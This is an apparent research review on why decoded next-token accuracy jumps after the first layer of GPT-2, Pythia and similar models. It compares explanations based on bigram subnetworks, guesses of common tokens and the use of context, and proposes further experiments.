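An eigenvalue describes how a matrix acts along one of its eigenvectors. A complex eigenvalue a + bi stretches by a factor of √(a² + b²) and rotates by the angle between a + bi and the positive real axis. For example, a two-dimensional matrix that doubles every vector and rotates it by 90 degrees has the eigenvalues 2i and −2i. Chang and Bergen ignored the stretch, because a feature that grows along the same direction still carries the same information, and took the median of the angles. This median gives a rough distance, from 0 to 180 degrees, between a layer and either end of the model.

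In GPT-2 Large, the median angle between the hidden states and the input embeddings is 0 before the first layer and 56.2 degrees after it. The angle to the final hidden states falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. That angle must end near zero after the last of the 36 layers, so the first layer makes about a third of the turn towards the output, and the other 35 average 1.3 degrees each. This is a sharp change for one layer, but it leaves the hidden state only about 10 degrees closer to the output than to the input.

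They then repeated the measurement on the bigram subnetworks. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the first layer raises the angle to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and lowers the angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Control subnetworks, chosen at random with the same number of weights in each part of the model, produced far less rotation. Pythia 160M's random subnetwork showed a small effect, probably because it keeps 8.5% of the weights, while GPT-2 Large's keeps only 0.10%.

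Chang and Bergen write in their abstract that the subnetworks "often" reproduce the sharp change, and their appendix includes a case where the match is weaker. All the full models they examined have a large first-layer rotation, but the bigram subnetwork of Pythia 1B, the largest model in the study, reproduces it to a smaller degree, though still much better than a random subnetwork does. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 Large's subnetwork reproduces the rotation well and both subnetworks are tiny fractions of their models.

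A separate test gives a better result for Pythia 1B. It compares layers by their covariance, which describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. In the full model, the covariance of the embedding output is very different from that of any later layer, and the bigram subnetwork reproduces this difference. The random subnetwork leaves the vectors almost unchanged, so all its layers have similar covariance. In the smaller models, random subnetworks also reproduce some of the difference, so the test is less informative there.

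Neither test decodes any tokens. A median angle summarises hundreds of directions, and most of them may have little effect on which token ranks first. Rotation towards the final hidden state isn't specific to bigrams, because that state contains everything the model has computed from the context. A first layer that only predicted common tokens would also move the hidden state towards the final one.

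### Removing the subnetwork

To test whether the full model depends on its bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's weights to zero, kept everything else, and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text. The loss rose sharply, and GPT-2 Large continued a prompt with nothing but line breaks. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

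They also compared this damage with the damage from removing an "optimal" subnetwork, found by training a mask to imitate the full model rather than the bigram table. Removing the bigram subnetwork was about as harmful, and sometimes more so, even though the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. In GPT-2 Small, the figure is 14.3%, about 7 times chance.

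The sparsest optimal subnetworks resemble the bigram table more than they resemble the model they were trained to imitate. When a model can keep very few weights, the most useful ones are apparently those that predict bigrams. This is perhaps the best reason to believe that the bigram weights matter to the real model, because the training objective for the optimal masks did not involve bigrams.

Chang and Bergen conclude from the collapse that the subnetworks are necessary for reasonable next-token predictions. But many of the deleted weights are in the first MLP, and the *Copy Suppression* experiment suggests that later layers use that MLP's output to identify the token at each position. Deleting the weights could therefore ruin the model's predictions by corrupting this information, even if the first layer's output were never a usable guess at the next token. The random control doesn't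 rule this out, because random weights in the first MLP may matter as little for identifying the current token as for guessing the next one.

### The same pattern in untrained models

The first MLP already contains the largest share of the subnetwork at checkpoint zero, when the model's weights are still random. An untrained model hasn't learned any bigrams, so the concentration at that point can only come from the architecture and the search method. The search covers an enormous number of subsets of the random weights, and some of them will happen to produce roughly the right outputs.

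Chang and Bergen suggest that the pattern is inherent in transformers that learn from a next-token loss, possibly because early layers receive larger gradients, which determine how each weight changes. The same kind of loss trains both the language model and the mask, so both could favour the first layer for the same reason. If so, the result from the untrained model would help explain why trained models store bigrams early.

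They also reply, correctly, that subnetworks in untrained models match the bigram table less well, but results in their own appendix weaken this argument. The table below gives bigram correlations for subnetworks with no penalty on size and for two versions with no layers. "GPT-2 Small, retrained" is a replication for which the researchers had saved checkpoints.

| Model | Trained | All weights random | Random layers, trained embeddings | Trained embeddings only | Trained embeddings plus a fitted linear map |
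|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

Giving the untrained models trained embeddings and unembeddings nearly eliminates the gap. The mask can then build a good bigram table from untrained layers, so a correlation above 0.95 is weak evidence, by itself, that training put a bigram table in the first MLP. However, these subnetworks keep around half the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same is possible with only 0.17% of the weights in random layers.

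The column for trained embeddings alone tests the direct path, which does poorly. The 0.680 for the retrained GPT-2 Small is weak evidence that the embeddings act as a bigram table, because the full model has exactly the same correlation with the table and is clearly not one. Rare tokens are surprising under almost any model, which is enough to produce a moderate correlation. Chang and Bergen conclude that the layers are needed to turn the embeddings into bigram predictions.

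Their other replies are stronger. The rotation and ablation results concern what the trained model does, and the first-layer rotation in the full models doesn't depend on any mask. Early in training, Pythia 1B's own predictions come close to the bigram table and then move away from it. Its bigram subnetwork keeps improving for about another 2,000 steps and is still present at the end of training, but it becomes less compact. With 500,000 weights, the best correlation falls from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. The researchers suggest that the model partly reuses those weights for subtler predictions, in which case the first layer of a finished model does more than a bigram lookup.

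### Bigram neurons in later layers

The conversion may also be more gradual than a first-layer account implies. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied single MLP neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons are easy to study because each one outputs exactly zero when inactive. The researchers searched the lower half of each network for token detectors, neurons that respond to one to five particular tokens and almost nothing else.

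The largest model has 5,351 token-detecting neurons. When one activates, it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of the activation. Multiplying that direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. A detector for "title" promotes "holder", one for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and one for "school" promotes "district". These are bigram predictions, and the three neurons are in different layers. In the 66-billion-parameter model, each layer has detectors for at most 1,500 tokens, but the layers detect mostly different tokens and together cover more than 10,000.

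Chang and Bergen respond that the shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one seems to happen much earlier than these neurons suggest, and that their own method identifies weights that are both necessary and sufficient. They describe the neurons as present across all layers, although Voita and colleagues looked for them only in the lower half. The findings conflict less than Chang and Bergen's response suggests. The two studies tested different models, and bigram subnetworks also include weights outside the first layer. Even 10,000 tokens are only about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, so most tokens have no dedicated detector. The first layer could make a rough guess for every token, and later neurons could improve the guess for some of them.

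More than 80% of the token detectors also make the tokens that activate them less likely. The "title" neuron, for example, raises the probability of "holder" and lowers that of "title" in the same step. Voita and colleagues present this as the first known example of a mechanism that specialises in removing information. They had expected the current token to fade gradually as later layers added information.

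Demoting a wrong token can matter as much for top-1 accuracy as promoting the correct one. Suppose the current token is "New", the correct next token is "York", and the embedding output ranks them first and second. Subtracting "New" makes the top guess correct even if the first layer adds nothing in favour of "York". Part of a rise in accuracy across the first layer could therefore come from demoting the current token. The size of this effect should depend on how strongly the embedding output decodes to the current token, which differs between models.

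Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model doesn't show sparse token detection in its neurons. It is also the only one that applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block instead of before it. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that apparently minor design choices can change which parts of a model do what.

### From a bigram subnetwork to an accuracy jump

Chang and Bergen explicitly don't claim that language models make bigram predictions partway through. They think neither the logit lens nor a learned linear lens can settle the question, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and a learned lens can do some of the conversion from current token to next-token prediction itself. The last column of the table above shows the problem with the learned lens. In Pythia 1B and the retrained GPT-2 Small, a single linear map applied to the embeddings,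 before any layer has acted, gives predictions that correlate with bigram predictions at more than 0.9.

The embedding output already identifies the current token, and the current token determines its whole row of the bigram table. The first layer can therefore only put existing bigram information into a form that the unembedding matrix converts into the right logits. On the bigram account, the jump is this change of format, and it is smaller when the lens has already made more of the change.

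This result is hard to reconcile with Balogh's tuned-lens scores for GPT-2 Small. If a linear map can extract bigram predictions from the embeddings, the tuned lens should have done well at the embedding output, yet it scored poorly there and gained 5.5 percentage points across the first layer. Chang and Bergen fitted their map to the output of a bigram subnetwork, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the full model's final output. The models also came from separate training runs, and a high correlation in surprisal doesn't guarantee that the right token ranks first. Any of these could explain the discrepancy, but some of the gain may also be something other than bigram prediction.

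A fairly simple experiment would help settle this. It would take the 6.2% of tokens that first become correct after GPT-2 Small's first layer and count how many are also the top guess of a bigram table. If nearly all of them are, the bigram account is sufficient for those tokens. If many aren't, the first layer must be using earlier tokens or some other cue. A high count would still need careful interpretation, because the bigram table's top guess is often a common word like "the", which the model could have predicted without using the current token.

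The other experiment is to delete only the part of the bigram subnetwork in the first MLP and measure accuracy directly after the first layer. If the bigram account is right, most of the gain from that layer should vanish. Chang and Bergen measured the loss at the end of the model, where the effects of damage to the first layer and to later layers are mixed together.

Both experiments would be worth running on newer models too. The bigram subnetworks come only from GPT-2 and Pythia, and the rotation match is weakest in Pythia 1B, the largest of them. The trained-lens result for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 could equally come from a bigram lookup in the models or in the lens itself.

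## How much of the jump comes from guessing common tokens?

Guessing common tokens without using the text can't explain the whole jump. Always guessing "the" would score about 4–5% on Wikipedia text, but GPT-2 Small reaches 9.0% after its first layer under the tuned lens, so its guesses must depend partly on the text. Common tokens could still account for most of the gain, because a model can guess them selectively, for example "the" after "of". Gupta and colleagues found that common tokens dominate the first layer's guesses in all four models they tested with the tuned lens. It is less clear whether the layer or the lens produces those guesses.

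### What a constant guess can score

As an invented example, suppose the five most common tokens in a text have frequencies of 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2.5%. A decoder that output the unigram distribution at every position would always rank these five tokens first. Its top-1 accuracy would be 5%, and its top-5 accuracy would be 17.5%, the sum of the five frequencies.

If top-1 and top-5 accuracy are both near zero at the embedding output, and the first layer only shifts the predictions to the unigram distribution, top-1 accuracy rises by about 5 points and top-5 accuracy by about 17.5. Top-5 accuracy can therefore rise 3.5 times as much as top-1 accuracy even when the predictions don't depend on the input text.

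Real frequencies are similar. Gupta and colleagues counted tokens in English Wikipedia, using the tokenizer of each of their four models. The ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 another 16–20%, the next 900 another 16–21%, and all the rest 35–40%. Adding these shares gives the score of a constant guess that lists the 10, 100 or 1,000 most common tokens.

| Where the correct token must rank | Constant guess of the most common tokens | Random ranking of GPT-2's vocabulary |
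|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4–5% (always "the") | 0.002% |
| Top 10 | 23–25% | 0.02% |
| Top 100 | 39–45% | 0.2% |
| Top 1,000 | 60–65% | 2% |

The constant guess gives the correct token a median rank somewhere between 100 and 1,000. So a lens that gives it a median rank of several hundred, out of 50,000, may reflect only which tokens are common.

Balogh also used Wikipedia text, so 4–5% is a reasonable estimate of the accuracy that always guessing "the" would achieve in his GPT-2 Small tests. Under the logit lens, the model's accuracy stays below that level until about the fourth layer. Under the tuned lens, it starts below that level and rises to about 9% after the first layer. At least 4 of those 9 percentage points therefore depend on something in the text.

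At the embedding output, the tuned lens has lower top-1 accuracy than a constant guess, even though an affine map can ignore its input and return a constant. This can happen because the lens is trained to match the model's whole output distribution, which doesn't guarantee the best top-1 accuracy.

### Which tokens the early layers guess

Gupta and colleagues tested four models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They gave each model the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, cut off at random word boundaries, and decoded every layer with the tuned lenses published by Belrose and colleagues. They then sorted each layer's top-ranked token into one of the four frequency groups above.

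In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer are among the ten most common, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common make up about 10% of the top-ranked tokens in early layers and roughly four times that share by the end. The other three models show the same trend.

Most of these early guesses change by the final layer. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3 8B, about 80% of the first layer's guesses from the ten most common tokens differ from the model's final prediction. For guesses outside the 100 most common tokens, the figure is close to 100%. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that early layers have little context and can't yet use the facts stored in the middle layers, so their guesses rely on corpus statistics.

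To support this, they imagine a model with no information about the text. They say its best strategy would be to pick one of the ten most common tokens, because those make up about 25% of the corpus. But a top-1 guess is a single token, so it would be right about 5% of the time. And unlike this imagined model, the first layer always has the current token.

The first layer probably makes some use of this information when it chooses among common tokens, since 20% of its guesses survive. If it guessed "the" regardless of the text, the guess would survive only where the model's final prediction was also "the". The ten most common tokens together make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions, or 3.3% each on average. For guesses that ignore the text to survive 20% of the time, a single token would have to make up 20% of final predictions, three-fifths of the share of all ten, which seems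 unlikely.

In newer models, Lombardo and colleagues found that 20% of guesses after layer 1 matched the final prediction. Common tokens could account for much of this agreement, though they didn't report which tokens matched. If 75% of guesses come from the ten most common tokens and a fifth of those match the final prediction, these tokens alone produce 15% agreement.

Gupta and colleagues also grouped the final predictions by part of speech. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3 8B, when the final prediction is a determiner such as "the", that token first reaches the top rank around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reach it closer to layer 20. They take this as evidence that easier predictions need fewer layers, and they may be right. But an early layer that guesses "the" almost everywhere will also match the final prediction wherever that is "the". Gupta and colleagues also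 measured the last time a token enters the top rank, but this doesn't remove the problem, because an early guess of "the" could stay at the top through the final layer.

### Does the tuned lens supply the guesses?

The tuned lens adds a separate constant vector, b_l, to the hidden state at each layer. If an early hidden state contained nothing an affine map could use, training would set b_l so that the lens returned the model's average prediction, which is close to the unigram distribution. Common tokens would then rank highest even though the layer had contributed nothing.

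In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues consider the related objection that the lens might learn to decode only common tokens, because it is trained to minimise KL divergence and common tokens affect that loss more than rare ones do. They offer three replies.

One weak reply is that common tokens dominate only in the early layers, even though every layer's lens is trained separately on the same loss. A lens should fall back on common tokens where it can extract the least from the hidden state, so we wouldn't expect this to happen equally at every depth.

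They also compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability at the final layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the two match well for the tuned lens, which shows that the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But training rewards this match, and a lens that always returned the average prediction would match perfectly.

The comparison helps explain how common tokens can rank first so often without getting too much probability. Suppose "the" has a probability of 5% at every position and every other token has less. It then ranks first every time. If a later layer gives "the" 50% at a tenth of the positions and zero elsewhere, its average is still 5%, but it ranks first only 10% of the time. A flat distribution is enough to put common tokens on top, so a figure such as 75% exaggerates how strongly the early layers favour them.

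The third, better reply is an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. Since "the" makes up 4–5% of the corpus, this left it with about as much influence as a token that makes up 0.005% of it. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers, so its weight in the loss is not the main reason it ranks so high.

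The lens could still favour it in other ways. The experiment changed the weight of only one common token. The tuned lens also applies the model's final normalisation, which in Pythia includes a constant that the experiment did not change. A cleaner control would be to train a lens on hidden states shuffled between positions, so that they carried no information about the text in question. Any remaining common-token guesses would have to come from the lens. The real first layer of GPT-2 Small should beat this control at least on accuracy, since its 9.0% is higher than any constant guess can score.

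The logit lens, which has no trained parts, gives the opposite result. Gupta and colleagues found that under the logit lens, tokens outside the 1,000 most common fill most of the top ranks in the early layers. They attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers, and suggest that rare tokens fill the top ranks because there are tens of thousands of them. Their comparison of average probabilities supports this, since the logit lens gives common tokens far too little probability early on.Guessing common tokens is therefore a poor explanation for a jump on a logit-lens plot of these models, even if it explains one under the tuned lens.

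### Where the frequency information sits

Part of a model's preference for common tokens is in its final normalisation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, this step centres and rescales the hidden state, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds a learned bias. With ĥ_l for the centred and rescaled hidden state, γ for the weights, β for the bias and u_b for token b's row of the unembedding matrix, the logit of b is

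logit(b) = u_b · (γ ⊙ ĥ_l) + u_b · β

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The second term is the same for every text and every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that such biases do much to make the predictions of GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model, reflect how often words occur in the corpus. They compare the effect to logit adjustment, a method for data with a few common categories and many rare ones, which corrects each category's logit according to its frequency. In GPT-2 Large and XL the effect is much weaker, so it is a less promising explanation for the abrupt change in the 48-layer GPT-2 that nostalgebraist plotted.

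The logit lens includes this bias at every layer because it reuses the final normalisation. The bias is already present at the embedding output, so it can't cause a jump by itself. But it could contribute if the first term strongly favours the input token before layer 1 and is more even afterwards. The bias would then have little influence on the ranking before layer 1 and much more after it.

An informal test posted online in 2026 gives some idea of the size of the effect in GPT-2 Small. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, the logits from the bias correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Over 60 prompts, the model's final prediction had a median rank of 43 under the logit lens after the first layer. When the tester subtracted the bias, the median rank was 910.

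So a constant that doesn't depend on the text accounts for much of the apparent success after layer 1. It doesn't account for all of it, because 910 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, whereas a random ranking would give a median of about 25,000. The test also tracked the model's final prediction rather than the correct token. That prediction includes the bias, so subtracting the bias from the lens alone should worsen the rank at any layer. The result shows how much the bias raises the score after layer 1, but without a rank for the embedding output, it doesn't show how much the bias adds to the jump.

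The same test illustrates how rank scores reward common tokens. Across all 60 prompts, a stripped-down J-lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces, yet it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the final normalisation in Llama models doesn't have this bias, so these models can't get their frequency information from it. Gupta and colleagues still found that common tokens dominate the early-layer predictions of two Llama models. In those models, the preference for common tokens must come from the hidden state, the unembedding matrix or the tuned lens itself.

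Stolfo and colleagues found that the last MLP is another source of frequency information. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, and calculated a direction in logit space from the logarithm of each token's frequency. They then fixed final-layer neurons, one at a time, at their average activations and measured the change in the model's loss. To see how much of this change involved token frequency, they repeated the measurement while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. For a small group of neurons, which they call token frequency neurons, the change in loss was then much smaller. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

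These neurons help regulate confidence. When Pythia 410M is less certain, its output tends to be closer to the unigram distribution (the correlation between entropy and divergence from that distribution is −0.63). One neuron moves the output towards the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

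A logit lens applied after layer 1 skips the last MLP, so these neurons can't produce a first-layer jump on a logit-lens plot. They could affect a tuned-lens plot indirectly, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which these neurons have already adjusted. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) also looks for frequency information at the end of the model, in the hidden state just before the unembedding. None of this work shows a unigram guess forming in the first layer.

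### Separating frequency from bigrams

Common-token guessing and bigram prediction can produce the same correct guess. In the previous section's invented bigram table, 18 of the 34 correct guesses were "the" after "of". Always guessing "the" would also get those 18 right, so more than half of the table's correct guesses are consistent with both explanations.

The useful positions are those where the two methods disagree. In the examples below, "the" is the most common token overall, and we assume "a" is the most common after "is".

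| Current token and correct next token | Constant guess | Bigram guess | What a correct first-layer guess would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of", then "the" | Right | Right | Either explanation |
| "New", then "York" | Wrong | Right | Bigram prediction |
| "is", then "the" | Right | Wrong | Frequency alone |
| "the", then "moon" | Wrong | Wrong | Use of earlier tokens |

One way to extend the bigram test proposed in the previous section would be to take the tokens that GPT-2 Small newly predicts correctly after its first layer and sort them into these rows. For top-5 accuracy, the same comparison would use each method's five best guesses. A few correct guesses in the third or fourth row could be luck, so the counts would need a baseline, such as the counts after shuffling the first layer's guesses between positions.

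A second approach compares whole distributions, but a model can get closer to the bigram distribution without learning any bigrams. Chang and Bergen's earlier paper, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), measured how far language models' predictions were from the unigram and bigram distributions during training. As the models learned the unigram distribution, they also got closer to the bigram distribution, because the two overlap. The average KL divergence between the two distributions was 3.86 for models that read from left to right. A model that knew only token frequencies would already be that close to the bigram distribution, so only a smaller divergence would be evidence of bigram knowledge.

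In their experiments, the models moved away from the unigram distribution and towards the bigram distribution, then moved away from that too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a later study of five training runs of a small GPT-2 model, in which the strongest correlation shifted from single-token frequencies to bigrams and then to longer sequences, up to at least five tokens.

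These results concern changes over training, where models learn token frequencies first and bigrams later. The layers of a finished model don't have to follow the same order. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks are concentrated in the first MLP, which suggests that both kinds of information could be available after one layer.

No published study appears to have made either comparison layer by layer. Doing so for GPT-2 or Pythia would take fairly little work, because tuned lenses for both are public and the two baselines need only token counts. The counts would have to use the model's own tokenizer and enough text to avoid zero frequencies, which make some KL divergences infinite. *The Direction of Ignorance* handles zero frequencies by counting tokens until a chosen share of the vocabulary has appeared.

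## How much does surrounding context add in the first layers?

Context probably adds little to the jump in GPT-2, the family where the jump is clearest. There is good evidence that the first layer reads earlier tokens, but GPT-2 seems to combine nearby tokens mostly in later layers. Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy the first layer loses without context.

### The argument from attention

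In a comment on *interpreting GPT*, one reader argued that we should expect a big jump at the first layer, because the embedding output has only a single token from which to predict the next word, while the first layer can use hundreds of earlier words. The reader added that the tokenizer makes one-token predictions especially poor. GPT-2's tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging pieces that often occur together, so the most predictable pairs are already single tokens.

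This argument makes a prediction that the bigram account doesn't. If context drives the jump, the jump should shrink when we remove the earlier tokens or stop the first layer's attention from reading them. A first layer that only looks up likely followers of the current token would score the same either way. With A_0 for accuracy at the embedding output, A_1 for accuracy after the first layer, and A_1′ for accuracy after the first layer without context, the share of the jump that depends on context is

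(A_1 − A_1′) / (A_1 − A_0)

For GPT-2 Small under the tuned lens, A_0 is 3.5% and A_1 is 9.0%. If A_1′ were 8.0% (an invented figure), context would account for 1.0 percentage point of the 5.5-percentage-point increase, or 18%.

A lack of context can't be the main reason the score starts so low. Under the logit lens, GPT-2 Small's embedding output scores well below a constant guess of "the", which uses none of the text.

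Some of nostalgebraist's examples also suggest that the 48-layer GPT-2 takes many layers to turn distant context into a guess. In the passage where "when people say" comes before "plasma" twice, the model correctly predicts the second "plasma" only in its very last layers. When a text repeats itself many times, the repetition affects the decoded guesses only in the upper half of the model. In both cases, first-layer attention had access to the earlier words.

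### What a split word needs

The need for context is clearest when the tokenizer splits a word. Researchers call it detokenization when a model combines the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "sectarian" into "sec", "tar" and "ian", and the model has just read "ian". What it can predict about the next token depends on how many of the pieces it uses.

| Pieces used | Words that fit | A continuation they support |
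|---|---|---|
| "ian" | Italian, guardian, librarian, sectarian | "and" |
| "tar", "ian" | vegetarian, humanitarian, sectarian | "ism" |
| "sec", "tar", "ian" | sectarian | "violence" |

A bigram table uses only "ian", so it can't do better than the first row. The first layer's attention could in principle read all three pieces at once, but it would get "sec" and "tar" as separate embeddings, since no earlier layer has combined them. The first MLP would then have to identify the word from "ian" and a weighted mixture of the other pieces.

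Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, show what happens when a model fails to combine the pieces of a word. They split words that tokenizers normally keep whole. When "shown" is a single token, the top three predictions of Llama-2 7B are "in", "on" and "below". Splitting the word into "sh" and "own" leaves the same three on top. Splitting it into "show" and "n" changes the top prediction to "ights", as if the model were completing "nights". Even after 32 layers, the model's final output is the kind of prediction we would expect from the last piece alone.

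### When models combine the pieces

To find where detokenization happens, Busigin and Pinter paired words whose splits share a last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama-2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. They copied the hidden state at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run after a given layer, then ran the remaining layers. Near the end of the model, they compared the result with the hidden state for "poor" as a single token. A score of 100% means the altered run came as close to the single-token state as the original "poor" run did, and 0% means the copying had no effect.

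The table below gives results for seven of the twelve models, with layers counted from one. Rotary encoding, which Llama-2 and many other recent models use, lets attention directly use the distance between two tokens. GPT-2 and OPT instead learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

| Model | Position encoding | Score after layer 2 | First layer to reach 80% | Total layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
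| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 82.8% | 2 | 28 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 74.0% | 4 | 24 |
| Llama-2 7B | Rotary | 60.5% | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 59.9% | 4 | 16 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 15.7% | 11 | 32 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 2.3% | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 2.3% | 8 | 48 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding lets a head pick out the preceding token in one step, while models with learned positions need several layers to identify the adjacent token. They haven't tested this explanation, though position encoding is the only design feature they examined that separates the fast models from the slow ones.

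Most of the transfer in Llama-2 7B happens in the second layer's attention. Copying its output alone gives a score of 53%, whereas copying any component of the first layer has no effect. Removing the first MLP's output at the last piece still does about as much damage as removing the second MLP's. That would make sense if the first MLP mainly processed the current token and the second layer brought in information from the neighbouring token.

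Models need more layers to reach 80% for words split into more pieces. Llama-2 7B reaches it at layer 3 for two-piece words and layer 6 for three-piece words, while GPT-2 XL reaches it at layers 8 and 15. If "sectarian" behaves like these words, "violence" is very unlikely to become a good guess after one layer.

These results are evidence against detokenization as the cause of the jump in GPT-2, because GPT-2 Large and XL have barely begun to recover the word after two layers. GPT-2 and Pythia also combine word pieces at quite different depths, which doesn't match the sharp first-layer rotation that Chang and Bergen found in both.

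However, the copying method can understate how much information the first layer takes from earlier tokens. After the researchers replace the hidden state at "or", later layers can still attend to "err" at the previous position and overwrite the copied information. A low score therefore shows that the model hasn't finished incorporating the first piece, though it may have started. The method also relies on artificial splits, and it can't test words that the tokenizer always splits because they have no single-token version for comparison.

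### What first-layer attention looks for

In GPT-2 Small, attention does begin to link word pieces in the first layer. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed this from the model's weights, mostly without running it on any text. They divided each first-layer attention score into six terms. The most relevant term depends on the identities of the two tokens:

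(e_i · W e_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i is the current token's embedding, e_j is an earlier token's embedding, W combines the head's query and key weights, and σ_i and σ_j are scaling factors from normalisation. A large value means the current token tends to attend to the earlier one.

When the current token is "iens", one head gives its highest score in the vocabulary to "sap", as in "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues then tested how well each head's scores pick out the tokens that often precede the current one in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best head scored 0.88, and eight of the twelve heads scored above chance.

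Two other terms depend on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. On real text, the head with the score of 0.88 did attend mostly to the nearest tokens. So the first layer can find "sap" from "iens". But an attention score measures only where a head reads, not how much its output changes the next-token guess, and Kamoda and colleagues didn't decode any guesses.

### Deleting and swapping layers

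*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also proposes detokenization as the first of four stages in language models. In the second stage, the model builds up features of the text, which it starts turning into next-token predictions only about halfway through its layers. The main evidence for the stages comes from deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Changing the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the output probabilities widely spread.

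Lad and colleagues list this sensitivity as a sign of detokenization, but it is weak evidence of how much context adds. Deleting a layer removes both its MLP and its attention, so the damage could come entirely from lost information about the current token. They treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, with the joining of word pieces starting immediately afterwards. That reading favours the bigram account, but it is too strong if taken literally, because Kamoda and colleagues found first-layer heads that attend to particular earlier tokens.

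Lad and colleagues also measured how much attention goes to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 preceding tokens. Early layers attend strongly to nearby tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. In one example from Pythia 2.8B, an attention head has the last piece of a four-piece word such as "shenanigans" attend most strongly to the first piece. This head is in a layer they label 2, so it acts after the first layer.

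Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, question how much the decline in attention to the previous five tokens can show. Later layers might attend to more distant tokens, or spread their attention over more of them, without using context any less. Csordás and colleagues instead measured what each layer adds to the residual stream, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. With a_l and m_l for the outputs of a layer's attention and MLP, and h for the residual stream that the layer receives, they computed two quantities:

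relative size = ‖a_l + m_l‖ / ‖h‖

cosine similarity = (a_l + m_l) · h / (‖a_l + m_l‖ ‖h‖)

The relative size stays fairly steady through the first half of the model and drops sharply around the middle. The cosine similarity is positive when a layer strengthens what is already there, negative when it erases some of it, and near zero when it writes in a new direction. Csordás and colleagues interpret the near-zero value at the first layer as a sign that the layer mainly brings in information from neighbouring tokens. That could be right, but an MLP that wrote a bigram guess in a new direction would also give a value near zero.

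Their other results suggest that models keep taking in information from context well after the first layer. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the hidden state of one token at a time with an uninformative average changed the answer at any depth up to about the middle, so the model was still using information from those tokens until then. In the 70B model, the logit lens's top five tokens begin to match the final top five only from about the middle, so any context the first layer gathers doesn't produce an early spike in this overlap.

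### Cutting off the earlier text

An informal experiment posted online comes closer to the test the comment calls for. The experimenters ran a model of about 30 layers on passages of ordinary text, then ran it again on only the last few tokens of each. They compared the two hidden states at the final token by cosine similarity, after subtracting the average hidden state so that features common to all tokens wouldn't inflate the result.

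With the last five tokens, the similarity started high, fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers, and then levelled off. With only the current token and a start-of-text marker, it was much lower, even right after the first layer, so that layer's output depends on the few tokens before the current one. Even with ten tokens, the similarity usually wasn't close to 1, so more distant text also has some effect.

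The effect of distant text varied with the kind of token. After the first layer, less common words and word fragments had almost the same hidden state with ten tokens of context as with the full passage. Common words changed more, and punctuation changed most. Truncation may have exaggerated the change in punctuation. Models sometimes direct unneeded attention to a full stop or line break early in the text, and truncation can put an ordinary full stop in that position.

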